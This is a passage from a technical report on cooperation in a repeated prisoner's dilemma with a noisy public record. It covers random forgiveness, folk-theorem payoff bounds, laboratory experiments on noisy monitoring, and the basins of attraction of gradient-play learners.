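One way to lower D is to forgive some bad reports at random. Suppose that after each bad report, a draw that both agents see turns it into a good one with probability φ. The agents then respond to the resulting record as before. A false alarm now survives only if the draw does not reverse it, so its probability falls to

f = ε(1 − φ)

The draw also reverses some correct reports of defection, so the probability of a missed defection rises to

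m = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − φ)

Adding the two gives 1 − f − m = (1 − 2ε)(1 − φ). Forgiveness therefore multiplies the effective discount factor by 1 − φ, and cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as κ(1 − φ) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The largest φ that satisfies this is

φ = 1 − (T − R)/(κ(T − P))

At this φ, a bad report costs exactly what deterrence requires, D = (T − R)/(1 − 2ε). Substituting this into R − εD gives the payoff per round from a good record:

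R − ε(T − R)/(1 − 2ε)

The payoff per round does not depend on the discount factor, δ. More patient agents can forgive more often, because a smaller chance of punishment deters them, but this does not raise their payoff. The table gives the results for δ = 0.95.

| Error probability ε | Payoff without forgiveness | Largest φ | Payoff at that φ | Long-run share of cooperation at that φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
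| 0.01 | 0.862 | 0.463 | 0.990 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.672 | 0.415 | 0.944 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.604 | 0.342 | 0.875 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 0.558 | 0.123 | 0.667 | 63% |

At ε = 0.1, forgiving about a third of bad reports recovers more than two thirds of the payoff lost to errors. Forgiveness helps even when the first record is equally likely to be good or bad, raising the payoff from 0.5 to 0.825. It helps less when the record is less accurate, because defection is already close to worthwhile and the agents can forgive few bad reports without making it so. Some loss remains in every row. The folk theorems address whether a different kind of strategy could avoid it.

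A punishment of fixed length does nearly as well. After a bad report, the agents defect for N rounds, ignoring the record, and then return to cooperation. At δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, it takes at least two rounds of defection to deter cheating, and with two the payoff from a good record is 0.844. This is below 0.875 only because N must be a whole number, which makes the punishment slightly harsher than necessary, while φ can take any value.

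Green and Porter's firms can also choose how much to restrain output, unlike agents who can only cooperate or defect. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, finds that a cartel which sets its trigger price and the length of its price wars optimally will generally produce more than the quantity that maximises joint profit in a single round. The firms give up some profit in normal times, but this reduces the temptation to cheat, so their price wars can be rarer or shorter.

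The draw has to be public. Suppose each agent instead decided privately whether to forgive, and cooperated after a bad record with probability 0.342. When it forgave, its partner would usually defect. At δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the agent would lose 1 immediately by forgiving and gain only about 0.52 in future payoff, so it would do better to stop. Private generosity can work with other strategies, though. Molander finds that a tit-for-tat player can repair the damage from noise with some unconditional generosity, without risking exploitation.

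People in laboratory experiments also punish less readily when signals are noisy. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that continued with probability 0.9 after each round. In one treatment subjects saw each other's actions, and in another they saw public signals of both actions, each wrong 10% of the time. The paper calls a strategy lenient if it doesn't punish after a single bad signal, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after punishing. (The draw above makes conditional cooperation both lenient and forgiving, since it can cancel the first bad report or any later one.) The most common cooperative strategies were all lenient when signals were noisy, while none was lenient when subjects saw the actions. Subjects cooperated at comparable rates in these two treatments.

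In an earlier experiment, Aoyagi and Fréchette's *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (2009) gave both players the same numerical signal, which tended to be higher when they cooperated. It tested five levels of noise, from none to so much that the signal carried no information. Cooperation fell as noise rose, as the theory predicts, but it was below the theoretical maximum at low noise and above it at high noise, where the best equilibrium has no cooperation. At all but one noise level, the strategy that best fitted the data was close to conditional cooperation, in which a player cooperates if the latest signal is above some threshold and otherwise defects.

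### What forgiveness does to stability

At the largest φ, an agent with a good record gets the same total from cooperating and defecting. The equilibrium is then no longer strict, and an agent can drift away from it without lowering its total. The equilibrium also fails if the agents slightly underestimate the error probability. If they set φ = 0.342 for an error probability of 0.1 and the true probability is 0.11, κ(1 − φ) is about 0.49, and cooperation is not an equilibrium.

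Agents can keep a safety margin by forgiving less. A larger margin against defecting means a costlier bad report, and false alarms impose that cost on cooperators too. Since (1 − 2ε) × D equals the gain from defecting plus the margin, the payoff per round is

R − ε(T − R + margin)/(1 − 2ε)

So each unit of margin lowers the payoff per round by ε/(1 − 2ε), which is about 0.01 at ε = 0.01, 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and about 0.33 at ε = 0.2. With a very accurate record, agents can have both a high payoff and a comfortable margin. At ε = 0.01, for example, a margin of 1, which equals the gain from defecting, still leaves a payoff of 0.98.

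With a less accurate record they have to choose, and the table shows the trade-off at δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1. The last column is for the equilibrium in which both agents randomise after a good record and defect after a bad one. It gives the probability of cooperating after a good record that makes the other agent indifferent between cooperating and defecting. With forgiveness, the condition for that equilibrium becomes 2κ(1 − φ)p² = 1.

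| φ | Payoff per round from a good record | Margin against defecting | Probability p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.604 | 2.17 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.729 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.806 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.858 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| 0.342 | 0.875 | 0 | 1 |

Raising forgiveness from φ = 0 to φ = 0.2 achieves three quarters of the possible gain in payoff but uses up three quarters of the margin. The last step, from 0.3 to 0.342, adds less than 0.02 to the payoff and uses up the rest of the margin. At φ = 0.342, p reaches 1 and the randomising equilibrium merges with the cooperative one. Without forgiveness, an agent can have some doubt about whether its partner will cooperate after a good record and still do better by cooperating, but at the largest φ any such doubt makes defecting the better choice.

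## What the folk theorems say about this game

With an error probability of 0.1, optimal forgiveness raises the payoff per round to 0.875, which is still below the payoff of 1 from full cooperation. But forgiving conditional cooperators look only at the latest record and a public draw. Agents could instead count bad records over many rounds, punish for longer, or treat one agent more harshly than the other. The folk theorems are general results about what such strategies can achieve in equilibrium. They are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the basic result long before anyone published it. Rasmusen (1992) describes their common core as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. The versions differ in how they define "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium", and in how they add up payoffs over an endless future.

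### When agents observe each other's actions

An agent that always defects gets at least 0 in every round, and a partner that always defects can keep it from getting more. So 0 is the agent's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff its partner can force on it.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that if players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the repeated game can produce any feasible average payoffs that give every player more than an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The players follow a pattern of play that produces those payoffs, and if anyone departs from it, they all play the one-shot equilibrium forever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff, even if less than the one-shot equilibrium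 payoff. Their theorem needs no further condition with two players, but with three or more, the set of possible payoffs must be rich enough for the players to punish one of them without also punishing the others.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the minmax payoff and the payoff from mutual defection are both 0, so Friedman's simpler construction is enough to prove the full result. Any pair of average payoffs inside the region with corners (0, 0), (1.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.5) is an equilibrium outcome if the agents are patient enough.

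Many of these outcomes are lopsided. Suppose agent 2 cooperates in every round, agent 1 defects in every third round, and any other defection leads to permanent defection by both. Their average payoffs are 4/3 for agent 1 and 1/3 for agent 2. At δ = 0.95, agent 2 expects a total of about 5.98 at the start of a round in which it must cooperate alone, and 0 if it defects instead. In the other rounds it could get 2 once by defecting, but cooperating is worth at least 6.68. So agent 2 does better by complying, and agent 1 has even less reason to deviate.

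The theorems don't single out one of these equilibria, since full cooperation, the lopsided pattern and permanent defection all qualify at the same discount factor. Jones and Zhang (2004), in *Rationality and bounded information in repeated games*, conclude that this makes equilibrium "essentially useless as a tool for predicting outcomes of real interactions". The theorems also don't show how players would reach an equilibrium, because the proofs assign each player a complete strategy. Garrido-Merchán points to results showing that "uncoupled" learners, which adjust without using each other's payoffs, can't be guaranteed to reach equilibrium in general. Independent learners are uncoupled, so these results apply to them.

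### When agents observe only the record

Now suppose that the agents cannot observe each other's actions, only the sequence of records. A strategy is public if it depends only on past records and public draws. Two public strategies form a perfect public equilibrium if neither agent can gain by deviating after any sequence of records. Conditional cooperation, with or without forgiveness, is such an equilibrium when κ is above the threshold.

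*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) shows how to study all such equilibria without listing strategies. Whatever happens this round, the players face the same game again in the next, so the rest of an equilibrium is itself an equilibrium. An equilibrium can therefore be described by the actions for the current round and, for each possible signal, the payoffs the players can expect from the next round on. These later payoffs must make the current actions worthwhile, and they must themselves be equilibrium payoffs. The set of all equilibrium payoffs is the largest bounded set in which every payoff can be produced this way, using later payoffs from the same set.

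In the game with a record, let v be the highest payoff per round that an agent can get in any perfect public equilibrium without randomised actions, and suppose v is positive. There are three possibilities for the first round of an equilibrium that achieves v.

If both agents defect, the agent gets 0 now and at most v per round afterwards. Its payoff is then at most δv, which is less than v, so this case is impossible.

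If one agent defects, the next record is good with probability ε whether or not the other cooperates. A promised reward that depends on the record therefore can't make up for what the other agent loses by cooperating, so it would defect too.

That leaves mutual cooperation. Let w(good) and w(bad) be the payoffs per round promised to the agent after each record. A defection gains T − R in one round, which has weight 1 − δ in the average, and lowers the chance of a good record by 1 − 2ε. To deter it, the promises must satisfy

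δ(1 − 2ε) × [w(good) − w(bad)] ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

The agent's own payoff is

v = (1 − δ)R + δw(good) − δε × [w(good) − w(bad)]

Since w(good) is itself an equilibrium payoff, it cannot exceed v. Putting in v for w(good), and the smallest gap that deters defection, gives

v ≤ R − ε(T − R)/(1 − 2ε)

The right-hand side is exactly the payoff from optimal forgiveness. Deterministic public strategies therefore cannot beat it, however much of the past they use.

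Randomised actions don't help either. If the other agent cooperates with probability q in the first round, the same argument with the numerical payoffs gives a ceiling of 2q − (1 − ε)/((1 − 2ε)q). At ε = 0.1, the ceiling falls from 0.875 at q = 1 to 0.55 at q = 0.9.

The equilibria with unequal payoffs also disappear, at least without randomised actions. Neither agent ever cooperates alone, so both get the same payoff. At ε = 0.1, the four-sided region of payoffs shrinks to a line between (0, 0) and (0.875, 0.875).

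A longer memory does let cooperation survive with less patience or a worse record. Under conditional cooperation, an error during a spell of defection ends the punishment early. Suppose instead that both agents defect forever after the first bad record. With the numerical payoffs, a good record is then worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − ε)) in total and a bad one 0. Defection doesn't pay if δ(1 − 2ε) times that value is at least 1, which simplifies to

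δ ≥ 1/(2 − 3ε)

At ε = 0.3 the right-hand side is about 0.91. Conditional cooperation fails at this error probability for every discount factor, but agents who are patient enough can still cooperate by punishing permanently. If they randomly forgive some bad reports before the permanent punishment starts, their payoff rises to the ceiling, which is 0.25 here.

No public strategy can sustain cooperation if δ is below 1/(2 − 3ε). Promised payoffs must lie between 0 and the ceiling, and when players are less patient than that, this range is too narrow to fit the gap needed to deter defection. At ε = 1/3 the ceiling falls to 0, so public strategies can no longer sustain any cooperation.

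### Why patience does not raise the ceiling

The ceiling does not depend on δ, so even agents who barely discount the future cannot exceed it. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) was the first paper to show that this can happen. In its game, two partners choose how much effort to make and see only a noisy outcome. Every equilibrium falls short of full efficiency by at least a fixed amount, however little the partners discount the future. But if they do not discount it at all, they can reach any efficient payoffs that both prefer to the one-shot equilibrium.

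Part of the explanation is that agents lose less to punishment when one punishment deters several defections. Suppose, contrary to the rules of the game, that the agents see their records in pairs, after every second round, and punish only if both are bad. Cooperators trigger a punishment with probability ε², and a single defection raises this to ε(1 − ε). If defecting gains an agent 1 and we ignore discounting within the pair, the punishment must lower the agent's payoff by 1/(ε(1 − 2ε)) to deter defection. Cooperators therefore expect to lose ε/(1 − 2ε) every two rounds instead of every round. At ε = 0.1 their payoff rises from 0.875 to about 0.94, provided they are patient enough for a punishment this large to be possible.

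When the agents see each record immediately, this scheme fails, because an agent that sees a good record in the first round of a pair knows that no punishment can follow and defects in the second. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom found the same effect in repeated partnerships, where reporting information sooner can make cooperation harder. Without discounting, players can review very long stretches of play, and the few defections that go unpunished near the end of each stretch have almost no effect on the long-run average.

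### A record that does not show who defected

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which a folk theorem holds with noisy public signals. The main condition is that, for each pair of players, there is an action profile (one action, possibly randomised, for each player in the game) at which no deviation by one of the pair produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by the other.

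The record fails this test because, when both agents cooperate, a defection by either one lowers the chance of a good record from 1 − ε to ε. Randomising cannot make it possible to tell which agent defected, because a single number describes the distribution of a two-valued signal, and each agent can only move that number up or down. A signal needs at least three values to distinguish deviations by two players with two actions each in the way the theorem requires.

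A related condition, individual full rank, requires each of a player's actions to produce a different probability distribution over records. The record meets this condition when both agents cooperate but not when only one does, because the chance of a good record stays at ε if the lone cooperator switches to defecting.

If a signal points to one agent as the defector, the strategies can shift some future payoff from that agent to its partner. This deters defection, and a false accusation wastes little because the partner gains when the suspect loses. For very patient agents, the waste becomes negligible. If the record points to neither agent, the only available punishments hurt both, as in Green and Porter's price wars, so each false alarm lowers both agents' payoffs.

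### Monitoring versus discounting

The ceiling depends on what the record can distinguish. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, ask how much information cooperation needs in the first place. They prove that in any equilibrium, and for any way a player might deviate,

deviation gain ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance)

The deviation gain is the player's gain per round from deviating, before any punishment, averaged over the course of play. Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the distribution of signals, and payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies from round to round. The bound holds because deterrence requires signals to depend on actions and future payoffs to depend on signals. Because players discount future payoffs, the effect on payoffs must also come fairly soon.

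If both agents are cooperating and the record is their only signal, the detectability of a defection is

(1 − 2ε)²/(ε(1 − ε))

which is about 97 at ε = 0.01, 7.1 at ε = 0.1 and 0.76 at ε = 0.3. Suppose the agents both cooperate in a share x of rounds, discounted like the payoffs, and both defect in the rest. The bound then becomes

x ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)/(δ × detectability)

At δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound allows cooperation in up to 99.3% of rounds, while public strategies can reach only 87.5%. Their bound is higher because it covers every way of distributing the same signals, including one where a neutral mediator receives them all and gives each player private recommendations. Such a mediator could hold records back and judge them in batches.

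They also prove a partial converse. With public signals, players can attain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than a one-shot equilibrium, provided 1 − δ is small relative to detectability. The simplest form of this result assumes a separate, independent signal of each player's action, so it does not apply here, where the record combines both actions into one report.

### The payoffs reveal the actions

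So far the record has been the agents' only evidence about each other, but the agents in both source papers have other evidence too. Arslan and Yüksel let each agent see its own past actions and payoffs, and the learners in *Gradient play in stochastic games* also observe their own rewards.

An agent can work out its partner's last action from its own payoff, so monitoring in this game is perfect, and the theorems of Friedman and of Fudenberg and Maskin apply. Agents can ignore the record and cooperate until they infer a defection from a payoff, then defect forever. With this strategy, they earn the full cooperative payoff of 1 per round whenever δ is at least 0.5. The table compares the discount factors needed for cooperation under different restrictions on what the agents may use.

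| Error probability ε | Smallest δ, latest record only | Smallest δ, all past records | Highest payoff from records | Smallest δ, actions inferred from payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.588 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.714 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | none | 0.909 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 0.35 | none | none | 0 | 0.5 |

Errors in the record affect cooperation only because both papers let policies depend on nothing but the current state. This restriction comes from the learning algorithms, not from what the agents can observe. At the error probability of 0.3 that Arslan and Yüksel report for their simulation, agents could cooperate fully if they responded to their own payoffs.

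Experimenters usually keep payoffs from adding information by making a player's payoff depend only on its own action and the noisy signal. That is impossible with this record because, when an agent defects, the next record has the same distribution whatever its partner did. A payoff based on the record therefore could not average 2 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. To make the record the only evidence, a designer would have to withhold the payoffs until the match is over.

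### Conditional cooperation against longer memories

This extra information does not undermine conditional cooperation, because it is no use against a partner that responds only to the record.

Jones and Zhang prove this in general. Suppose all of a player's opponents base their actions on some summary of the history, and each new value of the summary follows from the previous value and the latest outcome. Then the player has a strategy that uses only the same summary and does at least as well as any strategy based on the full history. They prove this by treating each value of the summary as a state of a stochastic game, so that the usual result for stationary opponents applies. An equilibrium among players restricted to the summary therefore remains an equilibrium when they can use the full history.

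When the agents use the record as their summary, conditional cooperation is an equilibrium among all strategies whenever κ is at least 1/2. Both agents would earn more if they switched together to strategies based on inferred actions, but neither gains by switching alone, so they can keep using the noisy record.

Jones and Zhang also list the equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma in which players remember exactly the last round's actions. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium after every history only if the payoffs and the discount factor satisfy an exact equation, which is δ = 1/2 for the payoffs used here. There are five other deterministic equilibria, including permanent defection. Two of them, including grim trigger, sustain cooperation and remain equilibria when the payoffs change slightly.

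*Repeated Games with One-Memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) proves a folk theorem for strategies that remember only one round, but it assumes that players have a rich set of actions. Players can then mark their place in a long plan by slightly varying what they do. An agent that can only cooperate or defect cannot do this. In the lopsided pattern above, for example, a round of mutual cooperation is sometimes followed by another and sometimes by agent 1's defection, so agents that remember only the last round cannot tell which comes next.

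### Is the cooperative equilibrium Markov?

Arslan and Yüksel call both of their equilibria Markov perfect, by which they mean that the policies are stationary and optimal from every state. This usage is common in work on stochastic games.

Economists often use a narrower definition. In *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (2001), Maskin and Tirole allow strategies to depend only on features of the past that directly affect current or future payoffs. The record has no such effect, since neither the payoffs nor the chance of a good record next round depends on it. The definition therefore treats the good and bad states as one. This leaves an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, whose only Markov perfect equilibrium is permanent defection.

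The disagreement is about terminology, since the same pairs of policies are equilibria under both definitions. It still affects how to read claims of "Markov" cooperation, because conditional cooperation in this game relies on rewards and punishments, as it usually does in repeated games. The distinction can also depend on a very small difference in payoffs. If a good record raised payoffs by even a thousandth, it would be payoff-relevant. A strict cooperative equilibrium would survive so small a change and would then count as Markov perfect under either definition.

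Folk theorems for stochastic games do not change this conclusion. Dutta's *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (1995) extends the perfect-monitoring result to games whose state changes with the players' actions. It requires, among other things, that the long-run payoffs available to patient players do not depend on the starting state. The game with a record meets this condition because the state does not affect payoffs. In 2011, Hörner, Sugaya, Takahashi and Vieille and, separately, Fudenberg and Yamamoto extended the result to imperfect public signals. Their theorems again require signals that separate the players' deviations. If the agents could see only the record, it would be both the state and the signal, and it would not meet this requirement, for the same reason as before.

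### When each agent sees a different signal

Both agents see the same record, so they always agree on whether a punishment has begun. Shigenaka, Yamamoto and colleagues (2016) explain in *Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with Observation Errors* that when signals are private, players no longer share an understanding of whom to punish or when punishment starts and ends.

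Suppose each agent saw its own copy of the record, with independent errors, and could not infer actions from payoffs. If both are certain to cooperate in the first round, an agent that then sees a bad copy knows the copy is wrong. Its partner has most likely seen a good copy and will continue to cooperate, so the agent has the same reason to cooperate as it would after a good copy. But if agents never punish after seeing a bad copy, either one can defect without losing the other's future cooperation.

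One solution is a belief-free equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is optimal whatever it believes about the other's past signals. Shigenaka and colleagues say that earlier equilibria of this kind sustained cooperation only when players were very patient or errors were very rare. They extend cooperation to more cases by adding a third action, which gives its user the same payoff as cooperating but harms the other player. With a gain from defecting of 1, δ = 0.95 and a 10% chance of each of the two possible wrong signals, the harm must be at least 1.5 to sustain cooperation.

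*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) considers strategies that remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor, so players need not know δ exactly. Conditional cooperation with a public record is such an equilibrium whenever ε is below 1/4. But when players see private signals with independent errors, the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round.

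### A laboratory test of better signals

If the theory describes behaviour, people should cooperate more when public signals make defection easier to detect. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested this with 144 subjects at the University of Konstanz and included 136 of them in the analysis. Each subject played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner and after two minutes of free chat. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8. On a scale where mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0, the expected payoff was 1.8 for a lone defector and −0.8 for a lone cooperator.

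After each round, both players saw a signal of each player's action, and each signal was wrong 20% of the time. A player's payoff depended only on its own action and the signal about its partner, so the payoff gave it no further information. In one treatment, the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals were identical whenever the players chose the same action and independent otherwise. If the signals differed in that treatment, exactly one player had defected, and each player could tell which one from its own action.

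When signals are correlated, players can use a new kind of grim trigger, cooperating until the signals differ. Two cooperators never punish each other by mistake, but when only one player defects, the signals still match by chance 32% of the time and the defection goes undetected. This strategy is an equilibrium if the continuation probability is at least 0.54, while grim trigger with independent signals requires at least 0.81. Bao and colleagues chose 0.8 so that cooperation would be an equilibrium only with correlated signals.

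Cooperation rates were nevertheless almost identical, at 78% with correlated signals and 79% with independent ones. Estimates for the last three matches show that the strategies differed.

| | Correlated signals | Independent signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 26% | 76% |
| Grim trigger on differing signals | 40% | 5% |
| Tit-for-tat on differing signals | 16% | – |
| Always defect | 6% | 12% |
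| Fall in cooperation over the first five rounds | 19 points | 9 points |

The estimated shares depend on which strategies the analysis allows. With a longer list, the share of always cooperating falls to 52% under independent signals, and the share of grim trigger on differing signals falls to 21% under correlated ones. The raw choices also show more leniency under independent signals. After cooperating and seeing a good signal about themselves but a bad one about their partner, subjects cooperated again 79% of the time when signals were independent and 33% when they were correlated. Subjects understood the better information that correlated signals gave them, but they used it to punish. Because some partners did defect, punishment was frequent and cancelled the advantage of that information.

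The experiment is a weak test of the prediction that cooperation fails with independent signals, because the continuation probability was only about 0.01 below the threshold. The chat before each match may also have raised cooperation in both treatments. The experiment is better evidence that subjects could use correlated signals to identify defectors but did not cooperate more as a result.

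## Learning by gradient ascent: which starting points lead to cooperation

The folk theorems describe which outcomes patient agents can sustain, but they don't predict which outcomes learning agents will reach. When κ is above 1/2, conditional cooperation and permanent defection are both strict equilibria of the game with a record, so the outcome depends on where the learners start. *Gradient play in stochastic games* studies this problem for agents that use gradient ascent, first with theorems and then with a simulation of this game.

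### Where gradient play stops

In gradient play, all agents update their policies at the same time, each moving up the gradient of its own payoff. To compute this gradient exactly, an agent has to know the game and the other agent's current policy. It treats that policy as fixed, even though the other agent is about to change it.

The process can only come to rest at a stationary point, where no agent's slopes offer it an improvement. A stationary point need not be an equilibrium in general. A climber on a low hill can't go up by taking a small step, even if there is a mountain nearby. Zhang, Ren and Li prove that stochastic games have no such low hills if every state occurs with positive probability under every set of policies. Stationary points and Nash equilibria are then the same thing. The proof uses an inequality known as gradient domination, which holds for one agent at a time while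 the others keep their policies:

gain from any change of policy ≤ M × largest gain predicted by the slopes

Here M is the largest factor by which the change can increase the share of discounted time spent in any state. At δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, with a first record equally likely to be good or bad, each record takes up between 12% and 88% of discounted time whatever the agents do, so M is at most about 7.3. If the gain predicted from an agent's slopes is at most 0.01, the agent can gain at most about 0.073 by switching to any other policy. If the predicted gain is zero, the agent can't gain by switching. The condition on states matters because the slope is always zero in a state that never occurs, however badly the agent would act there.

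This result means that a single learner using gradient ascent can't get stuck below the optimum, but with two learners it means only that neither can do better by changing alone. If neither agent cooperates after a bad record and κ is above 1/2, the game has three stationary points: permanent defection, conditional cooperation, and the equilibrium in which both agents randomise after a good record.

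### The guaranteed radius

Gradient play does not always converge, but Zhang, Ren and Li prove that it converges to a strict equilibrium if it starts close enough. At a strict equilibrium, every other action is worse by a definite margin. Small changes in the policies change the gradients only slightly, so near the equilibrium the gradients still point towards it. Each step then covers at least a fixed distance, so the agents reach the equilibrium in a finite number of steps.

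The theorem also states how close is close enough. For each agent and state, multiply the margin against the wrong action by the discounted number of rounds spent in that state, and let Δ be the smallest of these products. The guaranteed radius is

Δ(1 − δ)³/(8 × number of agents × number of states × total number of actions)

At δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, two conditional cooperators spend 10 discounted rounds with each record if the first record is equally likely to be good or bad. The margin is 2.17 after a good record and 1 after a bad one, so Δ is 10. With two agents, two states and four actions in total, the radius is 10 × 0.000125/128, or about 9.8 × 10⁻⁶.

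That overstates the radius slightly, because the theorem assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, and rescaling the payoffs to fit reduces the radius to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. The distance also counts the change in both actions' probabilities, so the cooperation probabilities can differ by at most half that. Each agent would have to start by cooperating with probability at least 0.9999984 after a good record and at most 0.0000016 after a bad one.

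The radius is so small because the proof has to allow for the fastest possible change in the slopes in any game with the same discount factor and numbers of agents, states and actions. The radius is a lower bound, so the true basin of attraction can be far larger.

A more accurate record does not increase the radius that the theorem guarantees in this game. Zhang, Ren and Li suggest that the theorem also explains why a more accurate record should enlarge the basin, since it raises the margin after a good record. But the radius depends on the smallest product, which comes from the bad record and is 10 at every error probability. If every match began with a good record, the radius would shrink as the record became more accurate, because conditional cooperators would spend less time with a bad one, and at ε = 0.01, Δ would be only about 2.8.

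### When agents estimate the slopes

Agents that don't know the game have to estimate their slopes from experience. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, study agents that keep their policies fixed during each match and update them before the next. Each match ends at random, so δ can be read as the probability that it continues for another round. At δ = 0.95, an agent gets about 20 rounds of experience per update.

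An algorithm called REINFORCE can estimate the slopes. After a match, the agent multiplies its total payoff by a score for each action it took, and the score is larger for actions it rarely takes. The estimate is right on average but can be extremely noisy. When an agent that cooperates with probability 0.01 happens to cooperate, that action enters the estimate with a weight of 100. The noise grows without limit as agents approach conditional cooperation, because that policy never cooperates after a bad record and never defects after a good one. Agents usually limit the noise by acting at random in a small share of rounds, which keeps every action's probability away from zero, and reducing that share over time.

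Giannou and colleagues prove that, with this remedy and suitably shrinking steps, learners who start near a stable equilibrium converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired if the steps are small enough. Every strict equilibrium is stable in their sense, so the result covers both conditional cooperation above the threshold and permanent defection.

They also show that learners can reach such an equilibrium exactly, after a finite number of matches. To do this, each agent keeps a running sum of all its estimated steps and cuts the result back to a valid probability only when it needs a policy to play. Suppose the running value for cooperation after a good record has reached 5. The agent then cooperates with probability 1, and still does so if one unlucky match lowers the value to 4. Under the ordinary rule, the agent would have cut the value back to 1 after each match, so the same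 bad estimate would lower its probability of cooperating below 1.

Giannou and colleagues give two reasons why the guarantee has to remain local. First, a game may have several equilibria, or cycles that trap the learners. Second, noisy estimates can carry learners out of an equilibrium's basin, however close to the equilibrium they start, and they may never return.

### The simulation

Zhang, Ren and Li simulated gradient play with exact slopes at δ = 0.95. Each agent's initial strategy was to cooperate after a good record with a probability drawn uniformly between 0.6 and 1, and to always defect after a bad one. They ran ten batches of 100 trials for each error probability and counted how many trials ended in conditional cooperation.

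| Error probability ε | Average share reaching cooperation | Standard deviation across batches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 47.8% | 5.1 points |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 4.3 points |
| 0.01 | 77.4% | 2.8 points |

At ε = 0.1, about half of the trials reached cooperation from starting points tens of thousands of times further away than the theorem allows. The rest did not, even though cooperation was a strict equilibrium and both agents initially cooperated most of the time after a good record.

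### The tipping point

The paper estimates the basin, the set of starting points that lead to cooperation, only by simulation. For small steps, the basin's boundary can be calculated exactly, and this report calculates it for the starting points used in the simulation.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities with which the two agents cooperate after a good record, and suppose that neither cooperates after a bad one. An agent never gains by cooperating alone after a bad record, so gradient play keeps both agents' probabilities of cooperating in that case at zero and changes only x₁ and x₂.

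After a good record, agent 1 expects bx₂ − cx₁ in the current round, and after a bad record it expects 0. Both agents cooperate after a good record with probability x₁x₂, so the discounted effect of the starting record shrinks by a factor of κx₁x₂ per round. To agent 1, a good record is therefore worth

V(good) − V(bad) = (bx₂ − cx₁)/(1 − κx₁x₂)

more than a bad one. Cooperating costs agent 1 c now, and it improves the next record only if agent 2 also cooperates. So the advantage of cooperating after a good record is

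κx₂ × [V(good) − V(bad)] − c = (κbx₂² − c)/(1 − κx₁x₂)

The denominator is always positive, so agent 1 becomes more cooperative if κbx₂² is above c and less cooperative if below. Its own probability x₁ affects only the speed of this change. Agent 2's probability x₂ is squared because agent 2 has to cooperate now for the record to turn out good, and again in the next round for agent 1 to benefit from a good record.

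The tipping point is the value of x₂ at which agent 1 is indifferent:

tipping point = √(c/(bκ))

If both agents start with a probability of cooperating above that of the randomising equilibrium, which is about 0.81 at δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, both become more cooperative until they always cooperate after a good record. If both start below it, both end up always defecting.

If one agent starts above the tipping point and the other below, the more cooperative agent starts to cooperate less because its partner cooperates too rarely, while the less cooperative agent starts to cooperate more because its partner cooperates often. The outcome depends on which agent crosses the tipping point first.

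To find out, note that the two agents' slopes share a common factor, which combines the time spent with a good record and the denominator above. It affects how fast the agents move but not the path they take. With equal step sizes, the path satisfies

(κbx₁² − c) dx₁ = (κbx₂² − c) dx₂

Integrating both sides shows that the quantity (κbx₁³/3 − cx₁) − (κbx₂³/3 − cx₂) stays constant along each path. It is zero at the tipping point, where x₁ = x₂, so it is zero along any path that leads there. Setting it to zero and dividing by x₁ − x₂ gives the boundary. The agents reach cooperation if

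x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² > 3c/(bκ)

At ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is about 1.97. For a pair that starts at 1 and 0.62, the left-hand side is about 2.00, and the pair reaches cooperation. The first agent falls to about 0.88 while the second climbs to 0.81, and then both rise. For a pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.7, the left-hand side is 1.93. The first agent falls to 0.81 while the second climbs only to 0.75, and then both decline to zero.

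If m is the average of the two starting probabilities and h is half the difference between them, the left-hand side equals 3m² + h². The average therefore matters most, but for a given average, an unequal pair does slightly better than an equal one.

The table gives the share of starting points that lead to cooperation at δ = 0.95. The third column covers the range used in the simulation, and the last covers all values of x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

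| Error probability ε | Tipping point | Share between 0.6 and 1 | Share between 0 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.811 | 46% | 7% |
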